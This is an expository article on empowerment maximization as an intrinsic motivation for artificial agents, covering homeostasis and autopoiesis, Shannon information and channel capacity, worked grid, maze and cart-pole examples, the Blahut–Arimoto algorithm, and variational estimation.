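# Empowerment maximization as a model of an organism's drive to stay alive

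## Background: staying alive and measuring information

An organism has to act to stay alive, for example by finding food and avoiding predators. A robot or a computer program has no comparable need, so its designers usually give it a goal, such as reaching a charging dock, winning a game or keeping a room at 20 °C. Empowerment maximization is a proposal for doing without such goals. An agent (anything that senses and acts) that follows it prefers situations in which its own actions could make a large difference to what it later senses. The proposal was inspired by living things, and it raises the question of whether such a drive can guide an artificial agent's behavior as the possibility of death guides an organism's.

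Some critics of AI doubt that any drive a programmer writes down could make things matter to a machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that things are significant to people because of the needs, desires, pleasures and pains of a human body, and that a machine would need a detailed model of such a body before anything was significant to it. Froese and Ziemke (2009) make a more general argument in *Enactive artificial intelligence*. They write from the enactive school of cognitive science, which traces the mind back to the way living bodies maintain themselves, and they argue that current robots have nothing to be concerned about because they continue to exist whether or not they do anything.

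### Keeping within limits

Physiologists have a detailed account of how bodies stay alive from hour to hour. Homeostasis, a term the American physiologist Walter Cannon introduced in the 1920s, means keeping particular internal quantities within bounds. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), gives blood sugar as his first example in *Design for a Brain*. Below about 0.06 per cent glucose the tissues starve, and above about 0.18 per cent other harm follows. When glucose falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn stored glycogen into glucose, and the animal grows hungry. When the concentration rises too high, the pancreas releases more insulin, the liver, muscles and skin take glucose out of the blood, and the kidneys pass some of it into the urine.

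Ashby built a definition of survival on cases like this. He wrote that every species has a set of essential variables, which bear closely on survival and are linked, so that a marked change in one sooner or later brings marked changes in the others. A man soon dies if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one has no such effect. An experimenter can find the essential variables without knowing any physiology, by disturbing each quantity in turn and noting which disturbances fade and which grow until the animal has turned into something very different. Ashby admitted that the line between essential and inessential variables is blurred, but thought a rough ranking was enough. By his definition, an animal survives as long as its essential variables stay within their limits, and its behaviour is adaptive if it keeps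 them there. Shivering and walking towards a fire are therefore both adaptive, because both keep body temperature within its limits.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby restated the idea in terms of sets. Of all the states a mouse could be in, including in four pieces or dissolved in a cat's bloodstream, only some count as "living mouse". The mouse survives an encounter with the cat if it starts in one of these living states and ends in one. If this holds from every living state, the mouse always survives, and mathematicians call the set of living states stable.

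Viability is slightly stricter. An organism is viable when it can go on living from its current condition, and the limits of such conditions form the viability boundary. A mouse in a cat's jaws may have a normal temperature and a beating heart, and so still be in one of Ashby's marked states, but it is no longer viable if it cannot escape.

Ashby applied the same scheme to a water bath that a thermostat holds between 36 and 37 °C. This generality appeals to engineers, but it has a drawback. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Situating homeostasis in organisms*, point out that Cannon, and the French physiologist Claude Bernard before him, had a broad conception of how organisms regulate themselves, which the cyberneticists narrowed to negative feedback, in which a deviation triggers its own correction. A water bath has negative feedback but, unlike an organism, it cannot die when its regulation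 fails.

### Having to keep going

The philosopher Hans Jonas centred his criticism of cybernetics on that difference. A target-seeking torpedo senses and steers, and an onlooker may say that it has a goal, but it exists just as well when it is switched off. A living thing, Jonas wrote in a passage that Froese and Ziemke quote, "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". This condition is usually called precariousness, meaning that a system falls apart unless it keeps acting to maintain itself. A robot with a flat battery remains the same robot and resumes once somebody recharges it, whereas a mammal without oxygen begins to lose brain cells within minutes and doesn't recover them when the oxygen returns.

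Jonas went further and held that concern comes from this precariousness. He thought that a thing which exists only by constantly regenerating itself cares about at least one thing, which is continuing to exist. Froese and Ziemke adopt this view but concede that it does not follow by logical necessity, and they ask readers to judge it by the coherence of the theory it makes possible. That is a modest defence for a claim that so much of the case against machines depends on. One can grant that organisms are precarious and still doubt that precariousness makes things matter to them.

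In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, to describe the kind of system that is precarious in this way. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, presented it as the organization of the class of systems to which living things belong, and ran a computer simulation of a minimal case. In Varela's later wording, an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which continually regenerate the network and mark the system off as a distinct unit. The standard example is a single cell. Its metabolism builds the membrane, the membrane keeps the chemicals of the metabolism from drifting away, and neither lasts long without the other.

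Maturana and Varela described an autopoietic system as homeostatic, with its own organization as the variable it holds constant (quoted in Guckelsberger and Salge, *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*). The wording sounds like Ashby's, but Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, consider the two approaches incompatible in their theoretical foundations. Ashby starts from a list of variables with limits, whereas autopoiesis starts from the network that makes the organism.

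By the late 1970s other writers were applying "autopoiesis" to social institutions, and Varela objected that they were confusing self-production with autonomy in general. He proposed the term organizational closure for the general property. The processes of an organizationally closed system depend on one another for their generation and together form a recognizable unit. They can occur in any domain and need not involve molecules or a membrane. In a mammal, for example, the heart pumps blood that carries oxygen from the lungs, the heart muscle needs that oxygen to beat, and the muscles that fill the lungs need the blood. Varela's own examples include the immune system and the nervous system. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) use the term operational closure and require that each process enable at least one other, be enabled by at least one other, and be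 precarious, meaning that it would break down without that support.

Closure is all-or-nothing. The network either holds together or disintegrates, so an organism could not use closure alone to tell a slightly bad situation from a very bad one. In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added a further condition, adaptivity, which is a system's capacity to tell whether it is nearing its viability boundary and to act so as to move away from it. When its states are close enough to the boundary, an adaptive system distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the boundary from tendencies that lead away, and responds differently to each. As a result, it reverses the tendencies towards the boundary, or at least brings them closer to reversing, before it reaches the boundary. The usual example is a bacterium that swims towards compounds it can metabolize and away from substances that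 inhibit its metabolism, changing course while it is still alive and intact.

### Giving an artificial agent something to pursue

Designers of artificial agents start instead from the behaviour they want, and most of them describe it using a few terms. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment; for a cleaning robot it might consist of the robot's position, its battery charge and the location of the dirt. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as moving forward or docking. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. The robot's designer might assign 1 to every state in which the floor is clean and 0 to all others.

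Since a robot may run indefinitely, designers usually make later rewards count for less. The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ to the power k of its face value. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the total it tries to make large is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35 now. With γ at 0.99 it is worth about 0.90, so a higher rate makes the agent more far-sighted. The cleaning robot will avoid running its battery flat if it can foresee the consequences, but only because it can't clean floors while stranded. If the designer rewarded it for being stranded instead, the same method of choosing actions would lead it to run its battery flat.

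Adding inputs that represent needs does not obviously help. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot with two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. These inputs affect how the robot moves, but they think "hunger" is the designer's description, and that saying the robot wants to drink is a metaphor at best.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv also raised a practical problem in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). Most functions that specify which situations a system should prefer suit one system and one task, and somebody has to design a new one for the next. Homeostasis, which seems to be nature's solution, is a simple mechanism found throughout the living world, but evolution settled separately in each branch of the animal kingdom which variables to regulate and how. An engineer who wants to copy homeostasis therefore still has to choose the variables by hand.

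One response is to look for an intrinsic motivation, a drive that does not depend on any particular task or on outside rewards. A baby who drops a spoon again and again to see what happens is a familiar human example. For an artificial agent, "intrinsic" has a technical and rather weak meaning. The designer still writes the rule, but the rule refers only to the agent's own sensing and acting, or to what it has learned, and never to task-specific things such as dirt or chess pieces. This leaves open whether such a drive could also be the agent's own in Jonas's sense.

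### Measuring information

To compare agents with quite different bodies, such a rule needs a common unit, and information theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, supplies one. Its basic quantity is entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. If X is a variable that takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

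Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable tells you, on average, about another. It is the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty that remains once you know X:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The second term, the conditional entropy, is the entropy of Y for a given value of X, averaged over the values of X. Written out in probabilities, the same quantity is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)]

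where p(y|x) is the probability of y given x, and the sum runs over all pairs of values.

Suppose an agent has two buttons, and each reliably lights its own lamp. If the agent presses the buttons equally often, an observer who sees only the lamps starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which will light. Knowing which button was pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between button and lamp is 1 bit. If both buttons light the same lamp instead, there is no uncertainty to remove, and the mutual information is 0. Adding more buttons that light that lamp would leave it at 0. Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same perceived result, and conclude that it has no control over the world.

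Mutual information depends on how the agent happens to behave as well as on the wiring. With the original two lamps, an agent that presses the left button three times in four conveys only about 0.81 bits, and one that always presses the left button conveys none, although it could have lit the other lamp at any moment. Channel capacity removes this dependence on habit. It is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

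C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

The two-lamp box has a capacity of 1 bit no matter how anyone uses it, and the one-lamp box has a capacity of 0. If faulty wiring makes each button on the two-lamp box light the wrong lamp one time in ten, its capacity falls to about 0.53 bits.

A second difference, which matters for a measure of control, is that mutual information is symmetric, while capacity has a direction, from cause to effect. A barometer reading gives exactly as much information about the weather as the weather gives about the reading. Capacity has a direction because, as Klyubin and colleagues stress, it assumes that the sender has complete control over the input. Moving the barometer's needle by hand does not change the weather, so the channel from needle to weather has zero capacity.

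Klyubin and colleagues proposed treating the route from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings as a channel of this kind, and called the channel's capacity the agent's empowerment. They hypothesized that seeking states with high empowerment, when there is nothing more specific to do, could act as the same drive in every species and help individuals survive.

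## What empowerment is and how it is calculated

The idea of empowerment grew out of examples in which having more options seems to help an agent whatever it does next. In the board game Othello, good players prefer positions that give them more moves, other things being equal. Klyubin and colleagues saw the same pattern in chimpanzees, whose choice of mates widens with status, and in people, who can do more things with money than without it. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, adds the example of a bacterium that feeds on sugar. The bacterium lives longer where sugar is plentiful, and so has more chances to move elsewhere and reproduce.

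Empowerment was meant to be a single quantity that would cover things like sugar, status and money, each of which matters to one kind of agent. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) list three properties that this quantity should have. It should be local, so that an agent can calculate it from what its next few actions would do, without a map of the whole world. It should be universal, so that the same formula applies to any agent whose sensing and acting can be described with probabilities, even if its body changes. And it should be task-independent, meaning that the formula includes no goal. Their everyday example is a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. People don't decide this by comparing how their lives would go with and without one.

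Counting the available actions, as Othello players do, would not measure empowerment, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. Whether two results differ also depends on who is looking. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same effect on the page but feels different to the reader. Klyubin and colleagues therefore count only the differences that the agent itself can sense. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will, but if the patient never perceives any effect of this, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

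### The definition

The calculation starts from the perception-action loop, the cycle in which an agent senses, acts, changes the world and senses again. At each time step t there are three variables: the sensor reading Sₜ, the action Aₜ, and Rₜ, the state of everything else. The action and the current state of everything else produce the next state, possibly with some randomness, and that state produces the next sensor reading. The agent's n-step empowerment is

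E = max over p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁) of I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Here Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ is a sequence of n actions, which the formula treats as one message, and Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading after the sequence ends. The number n is the horizon. I is the mutual information between the sequence and the reading. It depends on how likely each reading is after each sequence, and these probabilities play the same part as the wiring in the two-lamp box. The distribution p assigns a probability to each sequence, and the maximum mutual information over all choices of p is the channel capacity.

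Channel capacity assumes that the sender has complete control over the input. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) therefore use an independent source of randomness to select the actions. Any information about those random choices that reaches the sensor must have come through the actions. They compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" of its body.

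Empowerment thus measures what an agent could do from where it is, regardless of what it does. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call this potential empowerment and contrast it with effective empowerment, the information that an agent's behaviour actually conveys. A hiker who stays on a summit with trails leading off in every direction has high potential empowerment. Effective empowerment comes from taking different trails down on different occasions. The distribution that achieves the maximum in the formula therefore serves only to score the state. An empowerment maximizer does not follow it, so it does not predict how the agent will act.

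Empowerment usually differs from state to state, and a calculation that ignores the state can miss control that the agent has. Suppose a hidden switch on the two-lamp box swaps the two wires half the time. An agent that knows the switch's position has 1 bit of empowerment in either position. For an agent that doesn't know it, each button lights each lamp half the time, so its empowerment is 0. Most studies therefore calculate empowerment separately for each state, or for each situation that the agent can tell apart. Salge and colleagues note that the average of these values is never lower than the value for an agent that cannot tell the situations apart.

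### Counting the states within reach

The formula becomes very simple in a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions always leads to the same reading. Once you know the actions, no uncertainty about the reading remains, so the mutual information is simply the entropy of the reading, which is largest when all the reachable readings are equally likely. The agent can make them so by picking one sequence for each reading and choosing among these sequences with equal probability. If N distinguishable readings are within reach, then

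E = log₂ N

Klyubin and colleagues illustrated this with an agent on an endless square grid. At each step it can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is 5 cells for one step, 13 for two and 61 for five. The 3,125 possible sequences of five actions end in only 61 cells, so the agent's five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it starts.

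They then put a box on one cell. If the box is fixed, it blocks some paths, and empowerment falls as the agent gets closer, to a minimum of 5.86 bits, or 58 cells. If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, empowerment rises near the box to as much as 7.79 bits, or roughly 220 combinations of agent and box positions. This is because two paths that end in the same cell may now leave the box in different places, so they count as different outcomes. If the agent can push the box but cannot sense it, empowerment is back to 5.93 bits everywhere, because the box's movements don't show up in the agent's sensor. Sensing a fixed box makes no difference, because its position never changes.

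In a second experiment the agent moved around a maze of 10 by 10 cells with walls between some of them. The longer the horizon, the more cells were within reach:

| Horizon | Lowest empowerment in the maze | Highest empowerment in the maze | Cells within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 bit | 2.32 bits | 2 to 5 |
| 2 steps | 1.58 bits | 3.70 bits | 3 to 13 |
| 5 steps | 3.46 bits | 5.52 bits | 11 to 46 |
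| 10 steps | 4.50 bits | 6.41 bits | about 23 to 85 |

At a dead end, an agent looking one step ahead can only stay or go back, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Cells with high ten-step empowerment also tended to have a short average path to all the other cells, even though average distance depends on the whole maze and the empowerment calculation looks only ten steps ahead. But the two measures can differ. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a predator, which would not change average distance but would change empowerment, provided the modeller treats being eaten as a state in which no action makes any difference.

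Salge and colleagues warned that the link with distance cannot hold in general, because the world may be quite different beyond the horizon. On the grid with the pushable box, it fails when the box is too far away for the agent to reach. Ji and colleagues have since proved a related result for an agent that can react to what happens on the way, with a random stopping time in place of the fixed horizon. The empowerment of a state is then the radius of the set of futures that the agent can bring about from there, where the distance between two futures depends on how easily one can tell them apart. Empowerment maximizers look for states at the centre of the largest such sets. This supports the idea that empowered states are central, but it concerns centrality among probable futures, so it does not by itself guarantee that the most empowered cell of a maze has the shortest average path.

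### When actions sometimes fail

Counting no longer works once actions have uncertain results, as with the two-lamp box whose faulty wiring lit the wrong lamp one time in ten. Suppose a robot has two actions, "left" and "right", and each moves it the intended way nine times in ten and the opposite way otherwise. Engineers call this a binary symmetric channel, which MacKay, in *Introduction to Information Theory*, illustrates with a disk drive that sometimes flips a bit. Because the two actions are equally reliable, the best choice is to use them equally often. The robot then ends up on each side half the time, so the entropy of its final position is 1 bit. Once you know the action, the remaining uncertainty is

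0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits

and the empowerment is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, the same as the capacity of the faulty box. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give the general rule: the capacity per symbol is 1 bit minus the entropy of the noise. One failure in ten thus costs the robot nearly half of its empowerment. If the actions failed half the time, it would have none, even though it would still move at every step. If they always failed, it would have a full bit again, because an action that reliably does the opposite of what its label suggests gives as much control as one that works.

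In this example symmetry showed which probabilities were best. In general one has to search for them, and the standard method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It starts with a guess and repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions with the most distinctive results:

1. Give each action v the same probability pᵥ. None may start at 0, because the later steps only multiply these numbers.
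2. Work out how often each reading s would then occur overall, by adding up pᵥ × p(s|v) over all actions.
3. For each action, calculate how far its results stand out from this overall pattern: dᵥ = Σ p(s|v) log₂ [p(s|v) / p(s)], where the sum runs over all readings.
4. Estimate the empowerment as the average of dᵥ, weighted by the probabilities pᵥ. Stop if the estimate has hardly changed since the last round.
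5. Otherwise multiply each pᵥ by 2 to the power dᵥ, rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and go back to the second step.

Salge and colleagues write the multiplier with e instead of 2, which fits natural logarithms, but a calculation in bits requires 2.

Adding a third action, "spin", shows how the algorithm works. This action leaves the robot on the left or the right at random. Each action starts with a probability of 1/3. Both positions are equally likely overall, so d is 0.53 for "left" and "right" and 0 for "spin". The first estimate is therefore two thirds of 0.53, or 0.35 bits. Since 2 to the power 0.53 is about 1.44, the new probabilities are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26, and the estimate rises to 0.39. After ten rounds, "spin" has a probability of about 0.01 and the estimate is 0.52. It approaches 0.53, which is the robot's empowerment with or without "spin".

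For longer horizons, the algorithm treats each sequence of actions as a single action, which soon requires a lot of computation. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of actions. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps but nearly ten million of ten. Salge and colleagues describe one shortcut, which is to keep only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and build longer ones from where they end.

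### Looking while acting

The formula above defines open-loop empowerment, in which the agent chooses a whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without adjusting it. Closed-loop empowerment lets later actions depend on what the agent senses along the way. In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected the two to differ little in most scenarios, and thought the closed-loop version would take far more computing.

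*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a grid world where the difference is large. A narrow corridor leads into an open square with a checkerboard pattern. Only left and right are safe moves on cells of one colour, and only up and down are safe on cells of the other. Any other action sends the agent to a trap, from which it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Safe moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was, so an agent that follows a fixed sequence soon makes the wrong move for its cell and falls into the trap. Open-loop empowerment is therefore low in the square, and it falls further as the sequences get longer. An agent that maximized it would stay in the corridor. When Gregor and colleagues trained an agent that looked before each move, it learned to travel safely to many parts of the square.

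To calculate the closed-loop value, Philippe Capdepuy replaced mutual information with directed information, a quantity that the information theorist James Massey had introduced in 1990 for channels with feedback. In the version that Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use, it is the sum

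I(A₁; S₁ | S₀) + I(A₁, A₂; S₂ | S₀, S₁) + …

where S now stands for the state of the world, which the agent can observe in full. Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the newest state, beyond what the earlier states already told. The maximum runs over all ways of choosing actions in response to what has happened. Fixed sequences are among these, so closed-loop empowerment can never be lower than open-loop empowerment. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, regard directed information as the right starting point because it is more general. For an agent that can look where it is going, it is also closer to what people mean by control.

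### What the agent knows

An agent that calculates its own empowerment must use its own model of the world, which may be wrong. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Polani, call the result subjective empowerment (*Active Inference*, 2026). Objective empowerment is calculated from the real probabilities. A pedestrian who believes that the button at a crossing changes the lights has some subjective empowerment over them, but if the button isn't connected, the pedestrian's objective empowerment over them is 0. The researchers would ideally measure true empowerment, which is what the agent can really do given its errors and preferences, but they admit that they have no working definition of it.

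Even an agent with no false beliefs may lack information. Wilson and colleagues use a T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of one randomly chosen arm and an electric shock at the end of the other. The agent can go left, go right, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it can't leave and keeps getting whatever it found there. At the start, each arm is equally likely to hold cheese or a shock, so the agent in effect has two options, an arm or the cue, and its empowerment one step ahead is 1 bit. If it enters an arm, its empowerment drops to 0 because nothing it does changes what it senses next. If it visits the cue instead, it can predict a different result for each of the three actions, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

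Only the agent's knowledge of the maze has changed by then. An observer who knew where the cheese was would have calculated 1.58 bits from the start. The gap between 1 and 1.58 bits is therefore due to the agent's ignorance, as with the hidden switch on the two-lamp box. This gap gives an agent that maximizes its own estimate a reason to gather information.

### What the modeller has to choose

The formula is the same for every agent, but someone has to choose its inputs. The most important choice is which part of the future counts as the sensor reading. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents this choice as a matrix that picks out the components of the future state that the agent seeks to control. The choice can matter a great deal, as in the examples of the pushable box and the T-maze. In a widely available software version of that maze, the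 agent observes its position, its reward and the cue separately, which gives 24 possible combinations. Each action then leads to its own set of observations, and empowerment is at its maximum from the first step. Wilson and colleagues had to build a simpler maze to see empowerment rise, so their result depends on their choice of observations as well as on the maze.

Empowerment also depends on whether the sensor reading covers only the final moment or the whole path. On the open grid, empowerment is 5.93 bits when the sensor records only the agent's final position after five steps. If the sensor recorded every cell on the way, all 3,125 action sequences would be distinguishable and empowerment would be 11.6 bits.

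The horizon can be too short or too long for the agent's world. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a small closed room may have as much empowerment as one in an open field, because all four neighbouring cells are free in both cases. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent in the 10 by 10 maze can get from any cell to any other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere, and it has no reason to prefer one cell to another. Empowerment is also the same everywhere if the sensor records every action the agent has ever taken, since every sequence of actions then leads to a different reading. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". In their comparison, beings who know everything and can do anything find no structure in the world, and have to act through humans with limited knowledge and power. Empowerment only distinguishes between states if the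 agent's powers and senses are limited, and the modeller has to choose the limits.

Resolution raises a similar problem with continuous quantities such as position or speed. Without noise, an agent could set such a quantity to any number of decimal places and then measure it exactly, so its empowerment would be infinite. Rounding makes the value finite but can produce false differences between states. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 and a modeller who rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.0 the agent can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2. The agent therefore seems more empowered at 1.5 than at 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere.

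A common alternative is to assume some random noise and limit how strong the actions can be. If the outcome is a single action plus noise that follows a bell curve, the empowerment is ½ log₂(1 + P/N), where P is the greatest average power allowed for the action and N is the power of the noise. If P is 15 times N, the empowerment is 2 bits. In a simulation without natural noise, the modeller also has to make up a value for N.

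### An agent that writes on its own sensor

Because the channel ends at the agent's sensors, an agent can have high empowerment without much influence on anything else. Klyubin and colleagues gave an example in 2005. An animal that lives in total darkness gains no empowerment from its eyes, so selection for empowerment would remove them if maintaining them takes resources. If the animal can also produce a flash that its eyes detect, the same selection would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing is useful.

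The problem is more serious for an agent that can write directly on its own sensor. Suppose the robot on the grid can replace its position reading with any 8-bit number. It can then produce 256 different readings, which gives it 8 bits of empowerment, compared with 5.93 bits from walking for five steps. It would still have 8 bits if somebody locked it in a cupboard, so empowerment would give it no reason to avoid being locked in. The original definition allows this because it requires only that actions affect the sensor through "everything else", and a wire from the robot's controls to its sensor is part of everything else.

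*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) deals with such cases by distinguishing three kinds of empowerment. In a deterministic world, each is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. For observation empowerment the outcomes are final observations, for state empowerment they are states of the world, and for interface empowerment they are conditions of the channel between world and agent, such as the lighting, a clear line of sight or permission to open a database. The robot in the cupboard has 8 bits of observation empowerment, but it has no state empowerment if the state of the world means the robot's position.

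Csaky proposes counting control over observations only when the agent exerts it by changing the world. Information about the actions can be lost between the actions and the world, and between the world and the sensor, but it cannot increase. Under this condition, observation empowerment is therefore never higher than state empowerment, and the robot's 8 bits no longer count. A simpler rule against agents influencing their own sensors would go too far, since switching on a light or turning one's head also changes what one senses. Csaky shows that an agent needs some interface empowerment to get reliable readings if they are possible only under conditions that don't arise on their own.

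The proposal works only once the modeller has decided what counts as part of the world and what counts as part of the sensor. A sensor's memory is physical, and if the modeller includes it in the state of the world, writing to it counts as changing the world. Control over the outside world can also be useless. In one of Csaky's test problems, the agent can either learn a hidden 4-bit fact that it will need later or set an unrelated 8-bit variable to any value. An agent that only maximizes empowerment chooses the variable and then has to guess the fact, with a one in sixteen chance of being right. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that things irrelevant to every goal under consideration can add unlimited empowerment. Csaky's remedy is to count a variable only if changing it would help the agent learn the relevant facts or would affect its reward. This solves the test problem, but it requires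 somebody to specify which facts and rewards are relevant, which empowerment was meant to make unnecessary.

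## How an agent maximizes empowerment and what it then does

Empowerment gives each state a score. Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent cannot raise a state's score by behaving differently there, and can only move to a state with a higher score. An empowerment maximizer therefore also needs a rule for turning scores into actions.

### From scores to actions

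The usual choice is the greedy rule. For each possible action a, the agent works out which states s′ could come next, averages their empowerment according to how probable they are, and takes the action with the highest average:

choose the a that maximizes Σ p(s′|s, a) E(s′)

Suppose a robot has 2 bits of empowerment where it stands and would have 3 bits on a platform at the other end of a plank. If it falls off the plank, it lands in a pit where its actions make no difference, so its empowerment there is zero. If the robot has a 90% chance of crossing safely, its expected empowerment from crossing is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 bits, which is more than 2, so it crosses. If the chance is 50%, the expected empowerment is only 1.5 bits, so it stays.

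Under the greedy rule, the agent compares the states it can reach in one step, and the empowerment of each depends only on the n steps after that. If all the neighbouring states have lower empowerment, the agent stays put even if a state with much higher empowerment lies beyond them. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) mentions three alternatives. The agent can treat empowerment as a reward and maximize its discounted sum over the long run, or it can count only the gain in empowerment from one state to the next. It can also act according to the distribution that achieves the channel capacity, which makes its behaviour much more variable.

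*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes agents that greedily maximize empowerment as moving to the accessible states with the most empowerment and staying there with high probability. Their behaviour varied only because the algorithm estimated empowerment imprecisely, so better estimates would have made it more uniform.

An agent that has many options but hardly uses them thus has high potential empowerment (the ordinary kind) but low effective empowerment. Philippe Capdepuy drew this distinction in 2011, calling the second quantity "actualized" empowerment, which Ji and colleagues renamed "effective". An agent behaves differently depending on which quantity it maximizes. With the two-lamp box, an agent that maximizes potential empowerment would look for boxes with more lamps, while one that maximizes effective empowerment would press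 both buttons equally often on the box it has.

### The cart and the pole

Balancing a pole on a cart is a standard test in control engineering. The pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a straight, level track, and the controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart back and forth. Engineers normally give the controller this goal explicitly, but in 2008 Klyubin and colleagues had it maximize empowerment instead.

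Their simulated pole was a metre long and weighed 100 grams, and the cart weighed a kilogram. The agent had two actions, a push of 10 newtons to the left or to the right. Its sensor measured only the pole's angle, which the researchers divided into 101 equal bins from flat on one side to flat on the other. They calculated empowerment over ten pushes, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sequences. Because small differences grow quickly in this system, they represented each starting state by 625 slightly different versions of it.

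When the cart and pole start at rest, empowerment is highest with the pole upright. It decreases as the starting angle increases, and beyond a critical angle it drops abruptly to zero. At those angles the agent's pushes are too weak to stop the pole from falling, so they make no difference to where it is after ten steps.

Certain states have 0.07 bits more empowerment than the upright position. In these states, the pole leans to one side but is already swinging back fast enough to pass through the vertical. An experimenter can start the system in one of them, but the agent cannot get into them and stay there by its own pushes. Klyubin and colleagues compare them to "Garden of Eden" states, which no earlier state leads to. The effect disappears if the agent turns the pole directly at its base instead of pushing a cart.

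The agent then followed the greedy rule. At each step it compared the ten-step empowerment of the state after a left push with that of the state after a right push, and chose the push that led to the higher value. It balanced the pole, although it had no plan to do so and looked only eleven steps ahead, because the states it could reach and hold were those near the vertical.

The agent balanced the pole without being given that task, partly because of the choice of sensor. A cart with a fallen pole still moves when pushed, so if the sensor had reported the cart's position, the agent would have kept some empowerment after the pole fell and had less reason to keep the pole up.

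### Estimating empowerment in large or unknown worlds

The cart-and-pole calculation was possible because the researchers knew the equations of motion and had only 1,024 action sequences to try. According to Mohamed and Rezende, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm requires computation proportional to Nᴷ × S², where N is the number of actions, K the horizon and S the number of states. For an agent with five actions and a horizon of five in a grid of 20 by 20 cells, this product is 3,125 × 400², or 500 million. If the agent instead sees the world as a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, S is the number of possible images, 2⁴⁰⁰, which has 121 digits. The algorithm also needs the probability of every outcome, which an agent in an unfamiliar world does not know.

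Mohamed and Rezende's solution relies on the symmetry of mutual information. Instead of asking how well the actions predict the result, one can ask how well the result reveals the actions. For a given starting state, this is

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A|S′)

The second term is hard to calculate, so they train a neural network, called a decoder, to guess the action sequence from the first and last states. If q(A|S′) is the probability that the decoder gives to the sequence the agent really used, then

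I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + the average of log₂ q(A|S′)

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound, which can be calculated with a stand-in distribution, here q, and never exceeds the true value. On the two-lamp box, H(A) is 1 bit if the agent presses the buttons equally often. A decoder that is always certain of the right button gives 1 + 0 = 1 bit, which is exact. A decoder that gives the right button a probability of 0.9 gives 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 bits. A poor decoder therefore underestimates the agent's empowerment.

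Training alternates between two steps. First the decoder learns from the agent's past experience, then the distribution over action sequences shifts towards those that the decoder can identify from their results. Another network learns to output the empowerment estimate for any state directly, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the search each time.

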